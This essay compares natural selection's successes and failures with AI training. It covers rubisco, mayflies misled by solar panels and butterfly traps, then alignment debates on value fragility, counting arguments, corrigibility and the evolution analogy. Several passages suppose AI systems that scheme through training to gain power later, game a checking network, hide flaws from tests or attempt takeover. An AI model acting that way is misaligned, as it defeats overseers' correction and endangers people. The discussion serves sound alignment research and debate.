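Rubisco is the usual example of a bad enzyme that evolution has failed to fix. It captures nearly all the carbon in living things, but it is slow, and it sometimes reacts with oxygen instead of carbon dioxide. In land plants this can happen in a quarter of its reactions, and the waste can reduce productivity by up to half, according to *Rubisco Adaptation Is More Limited by Phylogenetic Constraint Than by Catalytic Trade-off* (Bouvier, Emms and colleagues, 2021). The enzyme arose about three billion years ago, when the air contained plenty of carbon dioxide and hardly any oxygen, whereas air is now 21% oxygen and 0.04% carbon dioxide.

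On one account, rubisco is about as good as it can be, because faster versions bind carbon dioxide less well. Early comparisons between species found strong correlations of this kind. Bouvier and colleagues objected that related species are not independent observations, because they inherited similar enzymes. After correcting for ancestry, they found that the trade-offs together explained only 6% to 9% of the variation between species, while ancestry explained 30% to 61%. The trade-off between speed and binding remained the strongest.

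On this second account, slow evolution is the main limit on rubisco's performance. Bouvier, Emms and Kelly (2024), in *Rubisco is evolving for improved catalytic efficiency and CO2 assimilation in plants*, found that its main subunit evolves more slowly than 98% of other proteins. In flowering plants, one amino acid changes every 7.2 million years. They estimate that the enzyme has still sped up from 2.6 to 3.4 reactions per second in the 160 million years since those plants arose.

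We can't tell from these percentages how good the enzyme could be. Related species may have similar enzymes because new variants seldom arise or because selection keeps them all near the same optimum, and Bouvier and colleagues count both as phylogenetic constraint. A weak correlation between speed and binding doesn't rule out a hard limit on combining them. Even if no rubisco can be both very fast and very good at binding, the two will be only loosely related if many rubiscos fall short of what is possible. Tcherkez, Bathellier and colleagues (2018) add in *Directions for Optimization of Photosynthetic Carbon Fixation* that biochemists still have a limited understanding of the enzyme's chemical mechanism.

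In *A map of the rubisco biochemical landscape*, Prywes, Phillips and colleagues (2025) tested 8,760 of the 8,835 possible single amino acid changes to a bacterial rubisco in *E. coli* that needed the enzyme to grow. About 72% were harmful. Fewer than 0.14%, or about a dozen, seemed to be improvements, all small. The team purified the enzyme from 11 mutants that had grown better, and none worked faster, so the cells had probably grown better because they made more of it. A few changes improved carbon dioxide binding by up to about threefold, but the two that the team could confirm in purified enzyme lost speed roughly in proportion.

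The map supports the trade-off account, at least near this one enzyme. But it covers only single changes, and the main fitness test used air with 5% carbon dioxide, over a hundred times the natural level, which makes good binding less valuable. In *The fitness landscape of a form II rubisco in a photosynthetic bacterium* (Hoffmann, Knave and colleagues, 2026), 8% of single changes to another bacterial rubisco were improvements, but that figure isn't comparable because computer models had picked out most of the positions as promising and the enzyme was working in a foreign host. A map of single changes also can't reveal combinations like one found in that study, where four changes together beat the starting enzyme, although three of them together were harmful and so was the fourth alone.

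*Rubisco is slow across the tree of life* (de Pins, Malbranke and colleagues, 2025) reports the widest search so far, which measured 221 rubiscos chosen to represent natural diversity and then tested close relatives of the fastest. None was much faster than 30 reactions per second, and the fast ones mostly came from organisms that live with little oxygen or that pump carbon dioxide towards the enzyme. We would expect this pattern if there were a trade-off between speed and binding. It would be surprising if so many lineages had missed an easy improvement for billions of years.

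Rubisco is therefore a poor example of a simple failure. The trade-off is probably real, the enzyme is still improving slowly, and the change in the atmosphere made its old weakness more harmful. Many plants have also evolved C₄ photosynthesis, which works around the problem by using other parts of the plant to concentrate carbon dioxide around the enzyme.

### Cues that stop working

Animals rarely perceive directly what is good for their fitness, so they rely on cues. An evolutionary trap arises when the environment changes and a formerly reliable cue leads to a bad choice. The CoinRun agents similarly kept running to the end of the level after the coin had moved.

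Mayflies must lay their eggs in water, which they recognise by the horizontally polarised light it reflects, but solar panels reflect such light too. In *Reducing the Maladaptive Attractiveness of Solar Panels to Polarotactic Insects* (2010), Gábor Horváth and colleagues measured the degree of polarisation at almost 100% for panels, compared with a typical 30% to 70% for water. Mayflies and other aquatic insects tried to lay eggs above the panels more often than above less polarising surfaces, including water. Dividing the panels with white lines, which do not polarise light, made them 10 to 26 times less attractive. Since the lines changed the polarisation and nothing else that mattered to the insects, the experiment is strong evidence that polarised light had misled them.

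Selection can also trap a population by adapting it to conditions that later change. Michael Singer and Camille Parmesan (2018) describe a case in *Lethal trap created by adaptive evolutionary response to an exotic resource*. Cattle ranching had brought a European plantain to a meadow in Nevada, where caterpillars of a native butterfly survived better on it than on their traditional plant. Over the following decades the butterflies evolved to lay eggs only on the plantain. When the ranchers removed their cattle in 2005, grass grew up and shaded the plantain, and the caterpillars, which need warmth, died out. The traditional plant grew in drier spots that the grass did not affect, so the population could have survived if some of the butterflies had still used it.

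### Hits and misses compared

| Target and outcome | Slope towards the target | Suitable variation | Selection | Environment | Did fitness track the target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-forming eye: hit in many lineages | Gradual | Probably plentiful | Long-lasting | Optics constant | Yes, where sharp sight helps |
| Faster growth on glucose: hit in all 12 flasks | Many separate improvements | Plentiful | Steady for decades | Constant | Yes |
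| Strong trimethoprim resistance: hit in three-quarters of simulated walks | Mostly open, with some low peaks | Every single-letter change allowed | Strong | Constant | Yes |
| Direct laryngeal nerve: missed | No small step known | Rare, with a misplaced artery | Probably weak | Roughly constant | Perhaps slightly |
| Repaired DHFR: 3 hits, 12 misses | One or two letters away | Rare beside gene-breaking mutations | Strong, for 50 days | Supplement falling | Only partly, while thymine was supplied |
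| Fully repaired translation: missed in at least some populations | Open, at least in part | Present | Weaker than selection elsewhere | Constant for 1,000 generations | Yes, as one part of growth |
| Mice without the *t* haplotype: missed | Open | Present | Strong in both directions | Roughly constant | No, at the level of the gene |
| Mayfly eggs in water: missed near solar panels | Unknown | Unknown | Very recent | Changed abruptly | Yes, but the inherited cue did not |

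Experiments support some of these differences well. The supply of variation matters, since altering *E. coli*'s mutation bias changed how many improvements were available, and new genes helped the panthers. The strength of selection relative to competing pressures matters too. In the experiment by Venkataram and colleagues, populations acquired more translation mutations when the replacement had damaged translation more. The link between cue and target also matters, since weakening the cue in the mayfly experiment largely removed the mistake. Evidence for the role of the slope comes from theory and measured landscapes of single genes, and the role is well supported at that scale. For whole organs such as the larynx, it is inferred from anatomy.

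The effect of a stable environment is more uncertain. The butterfly and the mayflies fit the idea that abrupt change causes misses, but biologists study traps because something has gone wrong, and nobody counts the species that coped with a similar change. The effect of the duration of selection is hard to isolate because rubisco, which has had three billion years, and DHFR, which had 50 days, also differ in nearly every other respect.

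We can't use the table to estimate how often selection fails, because people pick striking failures just as they pick striking cases of convergence. It is also easy to name a cause of failure after the fact. A fair test would predict the outcome from the conditions before running the experiment. Venkataram and colleagues came closest to this when they predicted which strains would stall.

Many of the hits and misses are consistent with each other because they concern targets of different widths. The hits are mostly broad functions, such as seeing or growing faster. In several of the misses, selection missed the best design but produced a worse one that still works. A giraffe can use its larynx, and every organism can translate its genes with the standard code. On this evidence, selection is much better at finding something that works than at finding the best version of it.

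The mice, mayflies and butterflies are different because mouse embryos, mayfly eggs and a whole butterfly population died. No fitness valley is known to have prevented adaptation in any of the three cases. The *t* haplotype spread because selection on the gene favored something other than healthy offspring, and the insects followed preferences that had served their ancestors well until people changed the landscape.

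## The argument that human values are a narrow target

Natural selection is better at finding designs that work than at finding the best ones, so it matters how much of a space counts as working. Many people who worry about advanced AI think that hardly any possible values would count. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Acceptable values fill a tiny part of the space of possible values.
2. Training does not concentrate enough on that part.
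3. Values that just miss it are about as bad as values that miss by a long way.
4. A powerful trained system will therefore probably have unacceptable values.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave an influential early version of this argument in his 2009 essay "Value is Fragile". He held that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals inherited in detail from human morality. In 2025, he and Nate Soares, the institute's president, developed the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about AI far more capable than any human. *IABIED Book Review* quotes the book's prediction that a mature AI's preferences will be "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained".

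Yudkowsky and Soares are confident in this forecast even though they call the preferences themselves practically impossible to predict, just as someone with a lottery ticket can be confident of losing without knowing which number will win. They also tell a story about intelligent birds that care deeply whether the number of stones in a nest is prime. This feels as natural to the birds as the wrongness of murder feels to us, and they suggest that our own values may be just as much an accident of evolutionary history.

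*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that the book relies on analogies and offers no theory that data could refute. This is a fair complaint about the lottery analogy, since every ticket has the same chance and nobody can aim for the winning one. The four steps are easier to test, because each could be false while the others are true.

### What makes the target small

Acceptable values can fill a tiny part of a space only if we have a way to measure the space. *Counting arguments in AI safety* illustrates the difficulty of choosing one with Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, and we draw a straight line across the circle at random. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how we pick the line. If we pick its two endpoints at random, the probability is 1/3. If we pick a random point on a radius and draw the line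 through that point at right angles to the radius, it is 1/2. If we pick the line's midpoint at random inside the circle, it is 1/4. Each method treats all the possibilities as equally likely but divides them up differently.

With values there are many more ways to divide up the possibilities. We could count settings of a network's parameters, the behaviours those settings produce, or descriptions of goals. Suppose we count descriptions, and each extra bit halves a goal's share of the space, as a strong simplicity bias would imply. If a full account of what people value takes a million bits, about the length of a long book after compression, its share is one in 10³⁰¹⁰⁰⁰. Now suppose the system already has a million concepts, one of which is "what people would accept". Picking out that concept takes only 20 bits, so its share is one in a million. The shares differ only because the language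 for describing the same values has changed. Pre-training on human text presumably moves a model some way from the first case towards the second.

One reader of *Counting arguments in AI safety* replied that friendly goals are a very small share of possible goals under almost any measure, unless someone builds specific information into the measure. The author answered with an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a vanishingly small share would give it legs, yet legs are common among such animals because selection favoured them. Nobody knows how hard it is to set up a training process that similarly favours leaving humans alive.

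I think the reader is right that acceptable values are a small target under most natural measures, and the author agrees that such counts provide some evidence. But "small" could mean one in a million or one in 10³⁰¹⁰⁰⁰, and training would have to narrow the search far more in the second case.

### Matching human values or being compatible with them

The size of the target also depends on what "human values" means. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett distinguishes three readings and argues that the argument fails on each of them:

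| Reading | Examples | Barnett's objection |
|---|---|---|
| What individuals want | Wealth, status and happiness for oneself and one's family | People do not share a single target |
| Rules for living together | Do not murder, do not steal | The target is not very narrow |
| Culture | Languages, tastes, styles | Changes to it are not clearly catastrophic |

On the first reading, the passage of time would itself be a catastrophe, because almost everyone who held the human values of a century ago is now dead. On the second, even aliens might arrive at a rule against theft, because it helps beings with different aims live together.

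The usual response to the second point is that such rules protect only those who count as persons. "Do not murder" has never applied to animals, and an AI might treat other AIs as persons and humans as animals. Barnett replies that AI systems learn from human data and will work within human institutions, so they will probably inherit human legal concepts, including the idea that humans are persons. Barnett claims only that this target is not extremely narrow, not that AI systems must inherit these concepts.

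Evolutionary lineages converge only under certain conditions, and convergence on rules against theft and murder may likewise require roughly equal power. People who can harm each other and will meet again gain from such rules. A system that no longer needed human cooperation would gain much less, so its respect for the rules would have to come from its values.

Yudkowsky has in mind a fourth reading that Barnett's list leaves out. It is roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, which Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition. This target is demanding, and philosophers have not managed to describe it.

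But an AI system does not have to match human values, under any interpretation of them, to be compatible with them. People live well enough under governments and employers whose tastes they do not share. The compatible values include those that match ours, those that make a system accept correction, and perhaps those that make it keep strictly to limited tasks. When a target consists of several regions, its difficulty depends mostly on the region that is easiest to hit. If matching human values took a thousand bits and accepting correction took fifty, the combined target would take slightly less than fifty.

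Compatibility becomes more demanding as a system gains power. A chatbot that cares nothing for people may do no harm, but a system that controls much of the world's industry would need to care enough about people, or hold back enough, to leave them farmland and breathable air.

### Aim and selection power

The philosopher William MacAskill objected to the inference that a small target will probably be missed. Most of the directions in which someone could fire a gun miss the target, but that is little evidence that a person who is aiming will miss. *IABIED Book Review* illustrates the opposing intuition with a Boeing 747, which nobody would expect to get by shuffling metal parts. Carlsmith shows what is wrong with this intuition using nearly the same example, borrowed from Ben Garfinkel, in which factories build cars even though most arrangements of car parts are not a car.

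We can state the disagreement in terms of odds:

odds after training = odds before training × (chance that training keeps acceptable values ÷ chance that it keeps unacceptable ones)

The first step of the argument concerns the odds before training, and the second concerns the ratio in brackets. Carlsmith gives an example about schemers, which are systems that behave well in training to gain power for other goals later. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every non-scheming goal. If each step of gradient descent can halve the remaining possibilities, a hundred steps are enough to overcome those odds. Carlsmith mentions an informal estimate that training a model with a trillion parameters could take more than a million steps.

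The halving must remove the right half, however. A step that removes half of the acceptable goals and half of the unacceptable ones leaves the odds unchanged. Suppose, as a simplification, that every one of a million steps multiplies the odds by the same ratio:

| Ratio per step | Effect on the odds of acceptable values |
|---|---|
| 1.0001 | About 10⁴³ times better |
| 1 | No change |
| 0.9999 | About 10⁴³ times worse |

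Since 2¹⁰⁰ is only about 10³⁰, a consistent advantage of 0.01% per step would more than make up for the target's small size, while a consistent disadvantage of 0.01% would make even a much larger target very unlikely to be reached. Real steps are less uniform, but the example shows why the target's size matters less than whether training favours it even slightly. On the plateau described earlier, where a system earns full reward whatever its goal, the ratio from reward is exactly 1.

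In his counting argument, Carlsmith assumes that training is powerful enough to find a system that scores well, so he counts only such systems. A system that wants what its trainers reward needs a fairly specific goal, while almost any long-term goal can motivate scheming if scheming works. So among high-scoring systems, there are more possible schemers than non-schemers.

The strict form of the argument concludes that training will probably produce a schemer. Carlsmith is wary of this because training may be more likely to produce some kinds of system than others. Similarly, if Bob's neighbourhood has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but we don't know which food he likes, it would be rash to put the odds at ten to one that he ate Chinese food last night. Carlsmith therefore gives more weight to a "hazy" version, which holds only that since many goals would lead to scheming,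 we should take the possibility seriously until someone gives a good reason why training would avoid it.

### A counting argument with a false conclusion

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, apply the same reasoning to whether trained networks work on new data, a question that experiments have already answered. A network must compute a fairly specific function to work on new data, but one that only memorises its training data can give any output on other data. There are far more ways to memorise, so by this reasoning training should nearly always produce networks that fail on new data.

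Their example is a network that learns to add pairs of four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible answers. The number of functions that fit the training examples has about 430 million digits, and only about one such function in 10 to the power of 185 million gets at least half of the remaining sums right. Yet trained networks do learn patterns that carry over to new sums. The counting argument also implies that larger networks do worse on new data, since they can express more functions, but wider networks usually do better.

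Belrose and Pope fault both the strict and the hazy argument for relying on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should treat all outcomes as equally likely when we know of no reason to favour any. The rule holds for dice because people make them fair, but it does not hold for neural networks. Belrose and Pope conclude that neither argument is any evidence for scheming.

The example refutes the inference from "most functions that fit the data are bad" to "training will probably find a bad one". In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares that inference with the creationist argument that proteins could not have evolved because very few amino acid sequences work. The comparison is a good one. Biologists could answer the creationists because selection keeps partial improvements, much as the guesser keeps the correct letters of Dawkins's phrase. To answer the argument about values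 fully, someone likewise has to say what feedback separates acceptable values from the rest.

Defenders of the narrow-target argument reply that the bias of training has to favour the intended values in particular, and a bias towards simple functions may not. With addition, the intended rule is much simpler than a rule with millions of arbitrary exceptions. With values, the alternative is something like "do whatever the raters will approve of", which may be as simple as the intended rule and fits the training data better wherever the raters are wrong. In CoinRun, the agent learned an equally simple goal instead of the intended one until training included a few levels where the two goals required different behaviour.

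Another reply is that networks avoid memorising partly because researchers have spent decades looking for methods that prevent it. They could do this because they could always easily test a method by holding back some of the data and measuring performance on it. But nobody can hold back a set of situations in which the system really could seize power.

Belrose and Pope also question whether an AI has the kind of goal this argument requires. Counting possible goals makes most sense if a system stores its goal in a separate slot that could hold any other. They expect training to produce a collection of habits instead, because keeping skills general enough to serve any goal is inefficient. On this view, a goal is only a convenient summary of behaviour, so once a system behaves well in the situations it is likely to meet, there is no further question about its true goal.

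They illustrate this with a hospital planner. A language model proposes many plans for an operation, and a second network picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. Given enough plans, they expect the planner to find ones that fool the second network, such as having the staff clean the operating theatre forever and never operate. Nothing in the selection process would favour plans that involve blackmailing the hospital's managers. This is a reasonable argument against assuming that every trained objective leads to scheming, but the planner in the example still fails to provide the patients' operations. The situations a system is likely to encounter can also change, as they did for mayflies when people put up solar panels. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that it is an open question which habits would prevail in unfamiliar situations.

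The title of their essay overstates the case. As Carlsmith says, if many kinds of goal would lead to an outcome, that is some reason to consider it. But the count alone cannot support a high probability, and most of the disagreement is about what training favours.

### No known training signal

One reply to MacAskill adapts his analogy of shooting at a target by supposing that the target is beyond the Moon and the gun is a musket. We can then predict that the shot will miss without knowing where it will land.

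The argument that the target is so distant starts with two ways to give an AI human values. One is to write the values down, which would require a better theory of ethics than anyone has. The other is to make the AI want to work out what people value and act on it. That requires a training signal that reliably produces this motive, and according to the rejoinder, developers have none. Imitating human behaviour is not enough, because the behaviour comes from conflicting drives, and a system could copy it without wanting to resolve those conflicts. Ratings and written principles have the same weakness, because they reward conduct that looks right.

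According to the rejoinder, capability is also easier to train than kindness. Almost any difficult task rewards better reasoning, so many kinds of training improve it, while only some push a system towards good values. A company that split its effort equally between the two would therefore make faster progress on capability.

This last claim fits biologists' finding that a trait useful in many environments evolves more often than one useful in few. The claim about distance is weaker because it covers only the full set of human values, written down or inferred, and leaves out easier targets such as accepting correction. It also relies on the lack of a signal *known* to produce the motive, which does not show that no available signal does. Building cars in factories required a good understanding of cars, but evolution produced eyes without any understanding of optics. Developers who do not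 know whether their training works have reason to worry, but we cannot infer from their ignorance how often it fails.

### Knowing human values and acting on them

The musket comparison also depends on how much a model has already learned about human values in pre-training. A model that predicts human text well has to represent much of what people approve of and object to. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that this had solved much of a problem Yudkowsky's institute once considered hard.

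The problem was value identification, finding a function people can use to judge how good any outcome is. Barnett distinguished this from building a system that understands human values, because such a system might lie about them or stay silent. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, gave judgements when prompted, and Barnett thought these were close to an ordinary person's. Yudkowsky had often cited the complexity of human values as a reason alignment would be difficult. If a company can get a usable version of those values from a large collection of text, that difficulty is smaller than it looked.

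Many readers replied that Yudkowsky and Soares had expected an advanced AI to understand human values but not care about them, much as a successful fraudster understands what the victims want. Barnett agreed that they had always said this, and did not claim that making an AI care would be easy. He claimed only that writing down the target had turned out to be easier than the institute predicted.

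A stronger objection is that, as with the railway switches, a function can agree with people about nearly every outcome and still be bad to optimise. Barnett set a lower standard, that the function judge outcomes about as well as humans do. But human judgement would also be a risky proxy for a very powerful optimiser to use, so a function that meets this standard could still be risky to optimise. It is also unclear which values the function represents, since the judgements people make today may differ from those they would make with more knowledge and time.

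Barnett's point still weakens the first step of the argument. In the earlier example, describing what people would accept took a million bits from scratch, but a system that already had the concept needed only 20 bits to pick it out. Something still has to supply those 20 bits. The system also has concepts of what people say they accept, what they reward, and what a clever speaker could talk them into accepting, and all of these fit most of the training data. A system can know how these concepts differ from what people would accept and still act on the wrong one.

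### When a near miss is a disaster

"Value is Fragile" argues that some near misses would destroy nearly everything of value, so it may not be enough for training to pick nearly the right concept. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, so it finds the single best experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind feels that it has made discoveries and found love, but does not care whether it really has. A third values discovery and friendship but not consciousness, so it fills the universe with machines that make real discoveries and feel nothing. Yudkowsky's essay "In Praise of Boredom" lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three human qualities where losing any one would destroy most of the future's expected value.

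Whether omitting one value ruins the outcome depends on how the values combine. Suppose an AI divides 100 units of resources among ten things people value, and giving x units to any one of them produces √x of value, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. If these values add up, the best plan gives each thing 10 units, for a total of 31.6. An AI that ignores one of the ten and divides the resources equally among the other nine achieves 30, or 95% of the maximum. But if the values multiply, so that a world with none of one thing is worthless, the same AI achieves zero.

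Consciousness is the best candidate for a value that multiplies. On many views, a world without any experience contains nothing good, whatever else it contains. Sympathy may be another, at least for the people who would die without it. Most human values seem to add instead, since a future without music would be seriously worse but not worthless.

An AI could also miss the target without leaving anything out. If it valued all ten things but thought the hundredth unit of each was as good as the first, it would put everything into whichever it valued slightly more than the rest. It would then achieve 10, about a third of the maximum.

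Some critics doubt that an AI could lack boredom. They argue that any agent that has to learn must try new things or it will get stuck. Animals that depend on learning, such as parrots and dogs, suffer when they have nothing to do, while animals that live mostly by instinct seem not to. Yudkowsky replies that useful exploration is much more limited than the human love of novelty. A standard problem in statistics supports him. Suppose a gambler can play two slot machines a billion times in total. One pays out 60% of the time and the other 50%, but the gambler doesn't know which is which. A nearly ideal strategy tries the worse machine only about a thousand times and plays the better one the rest of the time. If the machines kept changing, though, the gambler would have to keep exploring. The critics' argument is therefore stronger when an AI has rivals that keep changing its environment than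 when one system controls everything.

Differences between people also pose a problem for the claim that near misses are as bad as far ones. People disagree about religion, family and freedom, yet few would say that a future run by a foreign culture had no value. Either human differences are tiny on the scale of possible minds, or value tolerates more error than "Value is Fragile" suggests. The first explanation is plausible for consciousness and boredom, which nearly all humans share. If it is right, the argument is about these shared features, which are probably much easier to describe than all of human morality.

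The harm from a near miss also depends on how the system acts on its values. MacAskill suggests that a system with somewhat wrong values might still prefer a safe arrangement with humans to a risky takeover attempt. Critics answer that taking over may become the safer option for a strong enough system, since people might otherwise build a less cautious rival. A system's caution therefore offers the most protection while AI systems are still fairly weak.

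### Systems that would correct themselves

A near miss also matters less if the system helps people fix it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a system corrigible if, among other things, it accepts and assists correction. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes his reasoning that an agent normally prefers to build successors that share its own preferences, so any mistakes in those preferences persist. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share its overseer's preferences, and it knows that the overseer would want mistakes corrected. An agent that starts roughly corrigible should therefore become more corrigible. In fitness landscape terms, the target would have a wide basin, and developers would only need to start somewhere inside it.

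*Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* extends the claim to any capable AI whose goals are close enough to those that people want, and names three requirements:

- The AI must be willing to change its own goals, and must remain willing after each change.
- The changes must aim at what humans want, so the AI has to care about that already.
- The changes must bring its goals closer to human values overall, without leaving the basin on the way.

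It is hard to make an AI willing to change its goals, because an AI that judges a proposed new goal by its present goal will always reject it. The essay's solution is that a made object has the purpose its makers intended, so an AI that understands its origins should conclude that it ought to share its makers' goals. But an AI could accept this account of its origins without adopting those goals. The argument works only on an AI that already cares what its makers intended, and nobody knows how much it would have to care.

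Gillen (2025) argues in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* that the process would stall. Suppose an engineer has to build a cargo ship that will survive a storm at sea after ten years of wear, but can test it only on a lake. The tests soon reveal leaks and bad handling, which the engineer fixes. Once the ship passes every test, more testing on the lake doesn't help with salt, wear and large waves. The engineer then needs a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. For an AI system, the storm corresponds to its situation after it has run large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own aims. Researchers have no good theory of how that would change its goals.

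Success on the lake can be misleading. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, 80 of which show up in tests, and each round of work fixes half of the visible flaws that remain. After ten rounds the tests find almost nothing, but the 20 hidden flaws are still there. Even a system that is willing to help doesn't change this if it can't foresee those flaws either. Training an AI against bad behaviour may also teach it to pass the test while leaving the cause in place, which moves a flaw from the visible group to the hidden one.

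Max Harms, who had proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal, has since accepted much of this criticism. Harms now thinks that the picture of a basin relies on a hidden assumption, because a system can behave almost corrigibly and still need a completely different design to become fully corrigible. Harms also found a serious error in the formula meant to define corrigibility. The formula subtracted the ordinary case, in which people's actions match their values, from an imagined case in which their actions express values that are not their own. An AI could therefore get a high score by serving people in the imagined case and ruining everything in the ordinary one. The error shows how a small mistake in specifying a goal can reverse its effect, and none of the researchers who read the proposal had noticed it.

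Harms still prefers corrigibility as a target, since it is simpler than human values and a near miss might be recoverable. Gillen accepts that better tests and better tools for looking inside models would improve the odds somewhat, but considers this route to advanced AI almost certain to fail. Gillen reached that estimate by listing the hidden flaws a system could have after passing every available test and judging roughly how likely each one is. The estimate is therefore partly a counting argument too, with the usual weakness that a long list of possible flaws does not show how often training produces them. Gillen concedes that searching for flaws in this way could exaggerate the risk, though it could also miss flaws nobody has imagined.

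*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* acknowledges that outsiders find it hard to accept Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence, but argues that people don't need to share it to think building a superintelligence now would be reckless. An engineer who thought a ship had a one in five chance of sinking would not need to be certain before keeping passengers off it.

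## What the evolution of human values shows about training

Yudkowsky and Soares base part of their confidence on natural selection, a search that has already produced intelligent minds. It selected our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, which counts the surviving offspring an individual has and helps its relatives have. But humans came to want sweet food, sex and status. For most of prehistory, people who pursued these things tended to leave more children. Today many people use contraception and drink sodas sweetened with sucralose, which provides no energy.

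Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that the 2025 book uses human evolution as its analogy for AI training. Yudkowsky made the point much earlier in an essay on Read the Sequences. Human brains make sex pleasurable without checking whether it can lead to children, although a human engineer would think such a check easy to add. The proposed lesson is that training a system for X may not produce a system that wants X.

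People draw a modest claim and a strong one from this history. The modest claim is that desires can outlast the conditions that made them useful. Human evolution is enough to establish this, and the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin are a second example. The strong claim, which most of the dispute is about, is that a trained system will usually retain almost nothing of what its developers were training for.

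### Did selection have a target to miss?

Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI risk, argues that selection favours particular traits and that fitness, which measures how strongly it favours them, was never the target. For example, a breeder who likes pale moths might own 100 moths, 36 with two copies of a gene version for paleness, 48 with one copy and 16 with none. The breeder lets all the moths with two copies reproduce, three-quarters of those with one copy and half of those with none. The pale version's share of the gene pool rises from 60% to 67.5%. Its fitness is 38% higher than the dark version's, although the breeder was selecting for paleness rather than fitness.

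In nature, the trait that natural selection favours keeps changing. Some bacteria make a toxin and its antidote, and spread by killing their competitors. Once every survivor has the antidote, cells that stop making the toxin save energy and take over. The antidote then becomes a waste of energy too, and when enough cells have lost it, toxin-makers can spread again.

On this account, we should compare AI training with selection for a trait that stayed useful, such as caring for children. Most people still care deeply about their children, and Sotala cites a 2022 survey in which only 22% of respondents neither had children nor wanted any. People also limited their families long before modern contraception. Foragers who carry small children from camp to camp have done so by infanticide, and the Ache of Paraguay killed about a fifth of their children. People have always weighed children against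 other things, and the balance shifts with circumstances.

A critic can use the moth example against the argument it was meant to support. If soot darkens the trees, a breeder who likes pale moths keeps choosing them, but birds eat the pale ones, so selection in the wild starts to favour dark moths. Survival and reproduction matter both before and after this change, so they describe the target better than either colour does. Sotala accepts the modest claim and rejects only the strong one.

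Developers can select a system for acting as if it cares about people in the situations that training includes, but not for actually caring. Natural selection also acted only on how parents behaved, and it still produced real affection for children, which is mildly encouraging. But nobody knows how many other motives would have kept children alive just as well, which limits the comparison with parental care.

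### Success by number of descendants

Jacob Cannell accepts that selection had a target and argues that selection hit it. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* scores a species by how many copies of its genes exist, and humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical great ape species. An AI project with an equivalent result would have succeeded beyond its developers' hopes, even if the AI never thought about their goal itself. Cannell adds that if intelligence usually led animals to stop reproducing, we might expect to find ruins left by intelligent dinosaurs or elephants.

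Readers objected that selection does not favour large populations. It favours genes that become more common than their alternatives, even if the population suffers. Suppose carriers of a gene leave 5% more offspring than non-carriers, but the gene also harms everyone, cutting each individual's offspring by 10% once all carry it. The gene still spreads from 1% to 99% of the population in about 190 generations. Once everyone carries it, a population that was previously steady shrinks by 5.5% a generation, because 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945.

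Cannell replied that species also compete, so a gene like this may die out along with its species. That can happen, but most selection happens among genes within a species. One critic called the reply a retcon, since anyone who names the target after seeing the result will find that the search hit it. The missing ruins are also weak evidence because, as far as we know, only one species has ever developed advanced technology, so there may have been no other attempts that could have failed.

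Cannell's argument does highlight that selection on humans has not stopped. Suppose people who strongly want children have 2.5 each on average, everyone else has 1.5, and children inherit the preference. Those who want children would grow from 1% of the population to half in about nine generations, or roughly 250 years. Widespread childlessness may therefore be temporary. Later correction can protect developers in the same way, but only while they can still correct their system, and only if they can do so faster than it causes harm.

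### Lifetimes, training runs and breeding

The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks the analogy compares the wrong processes. A human mind results from two searches, one inside the other. Selection changes the genome slightly in each generation, and the genome builds a brain that learns for a lifetime. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years, while the genome changes once. Death then wipes out nearly everything the brain learned. Once culture could pass on even a ten-thousandth of it, human knowledge could grow about 100,000 times faster than the genome changed.

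This would explain why human abilities leapt ahead while the inherited drives stayed much the same. Soares has predicted a similar "sharp left turn" for AI, in which a system's abilities suddenly extend to new fields but its good conduct does not. Pope sees no reason to expect one from this cause, because gradient descent directly changes the parameters that hold what a model has learned, and developers do not delete those parameters after every step. Progress could still be fast if AI systems do AI research or collect their own training data, but Pope expects smaller jumps than culture produced in humans, and opportunities to test safety methods along the way.

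Pope also argues that ancestral and modern humans are two systems trained on different data, rather than one system trained in the Stone Age and tested in modern life. Every person starts learning afresh, and a child who grows up with ice cream and contraception learns from them. This is a good objection to the analogy, but it does not remove the worry. The taste for sugar comes largely from the genome, so it carries over from the old conditions. And each CoinRun agent was a single system, trained directly, that pursued the wrong thing once the coin moved.

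Other critics compare training with selective breeding, because breeders, like developers, choose both the conditions and what to select. Dogs have smaller adrenal glands and less of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves. They also have a strong hormonal response to human faces, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. Gradient descent should have an advantage over breeding because it does not depend on chance mutations. Christiano has suggested that if the smartest friendly individuals ran a breeding programme carefully and continuously, it would plausibly keep working far beyond present human abilities.

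But breeders can select only for what they notice. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry and Friederich, 2025) quotes Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", and mentions potato varieties that turned poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene. Dogs have also never had the power to run the world. A superintelligent dog might prefer devoted owners of its own design to human ones. This would be hard to test for in advance, just as a general who behaves well with one battalion may still rebel with an army.

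MacAskill makes the more basic point that evolution was not trying to produce anything, whereas developers are. They can watch a system in many situations, including ones designed to provoke bad behaviour. They can also correct it in detail, examine its internal workings and train it away from a desire for power.

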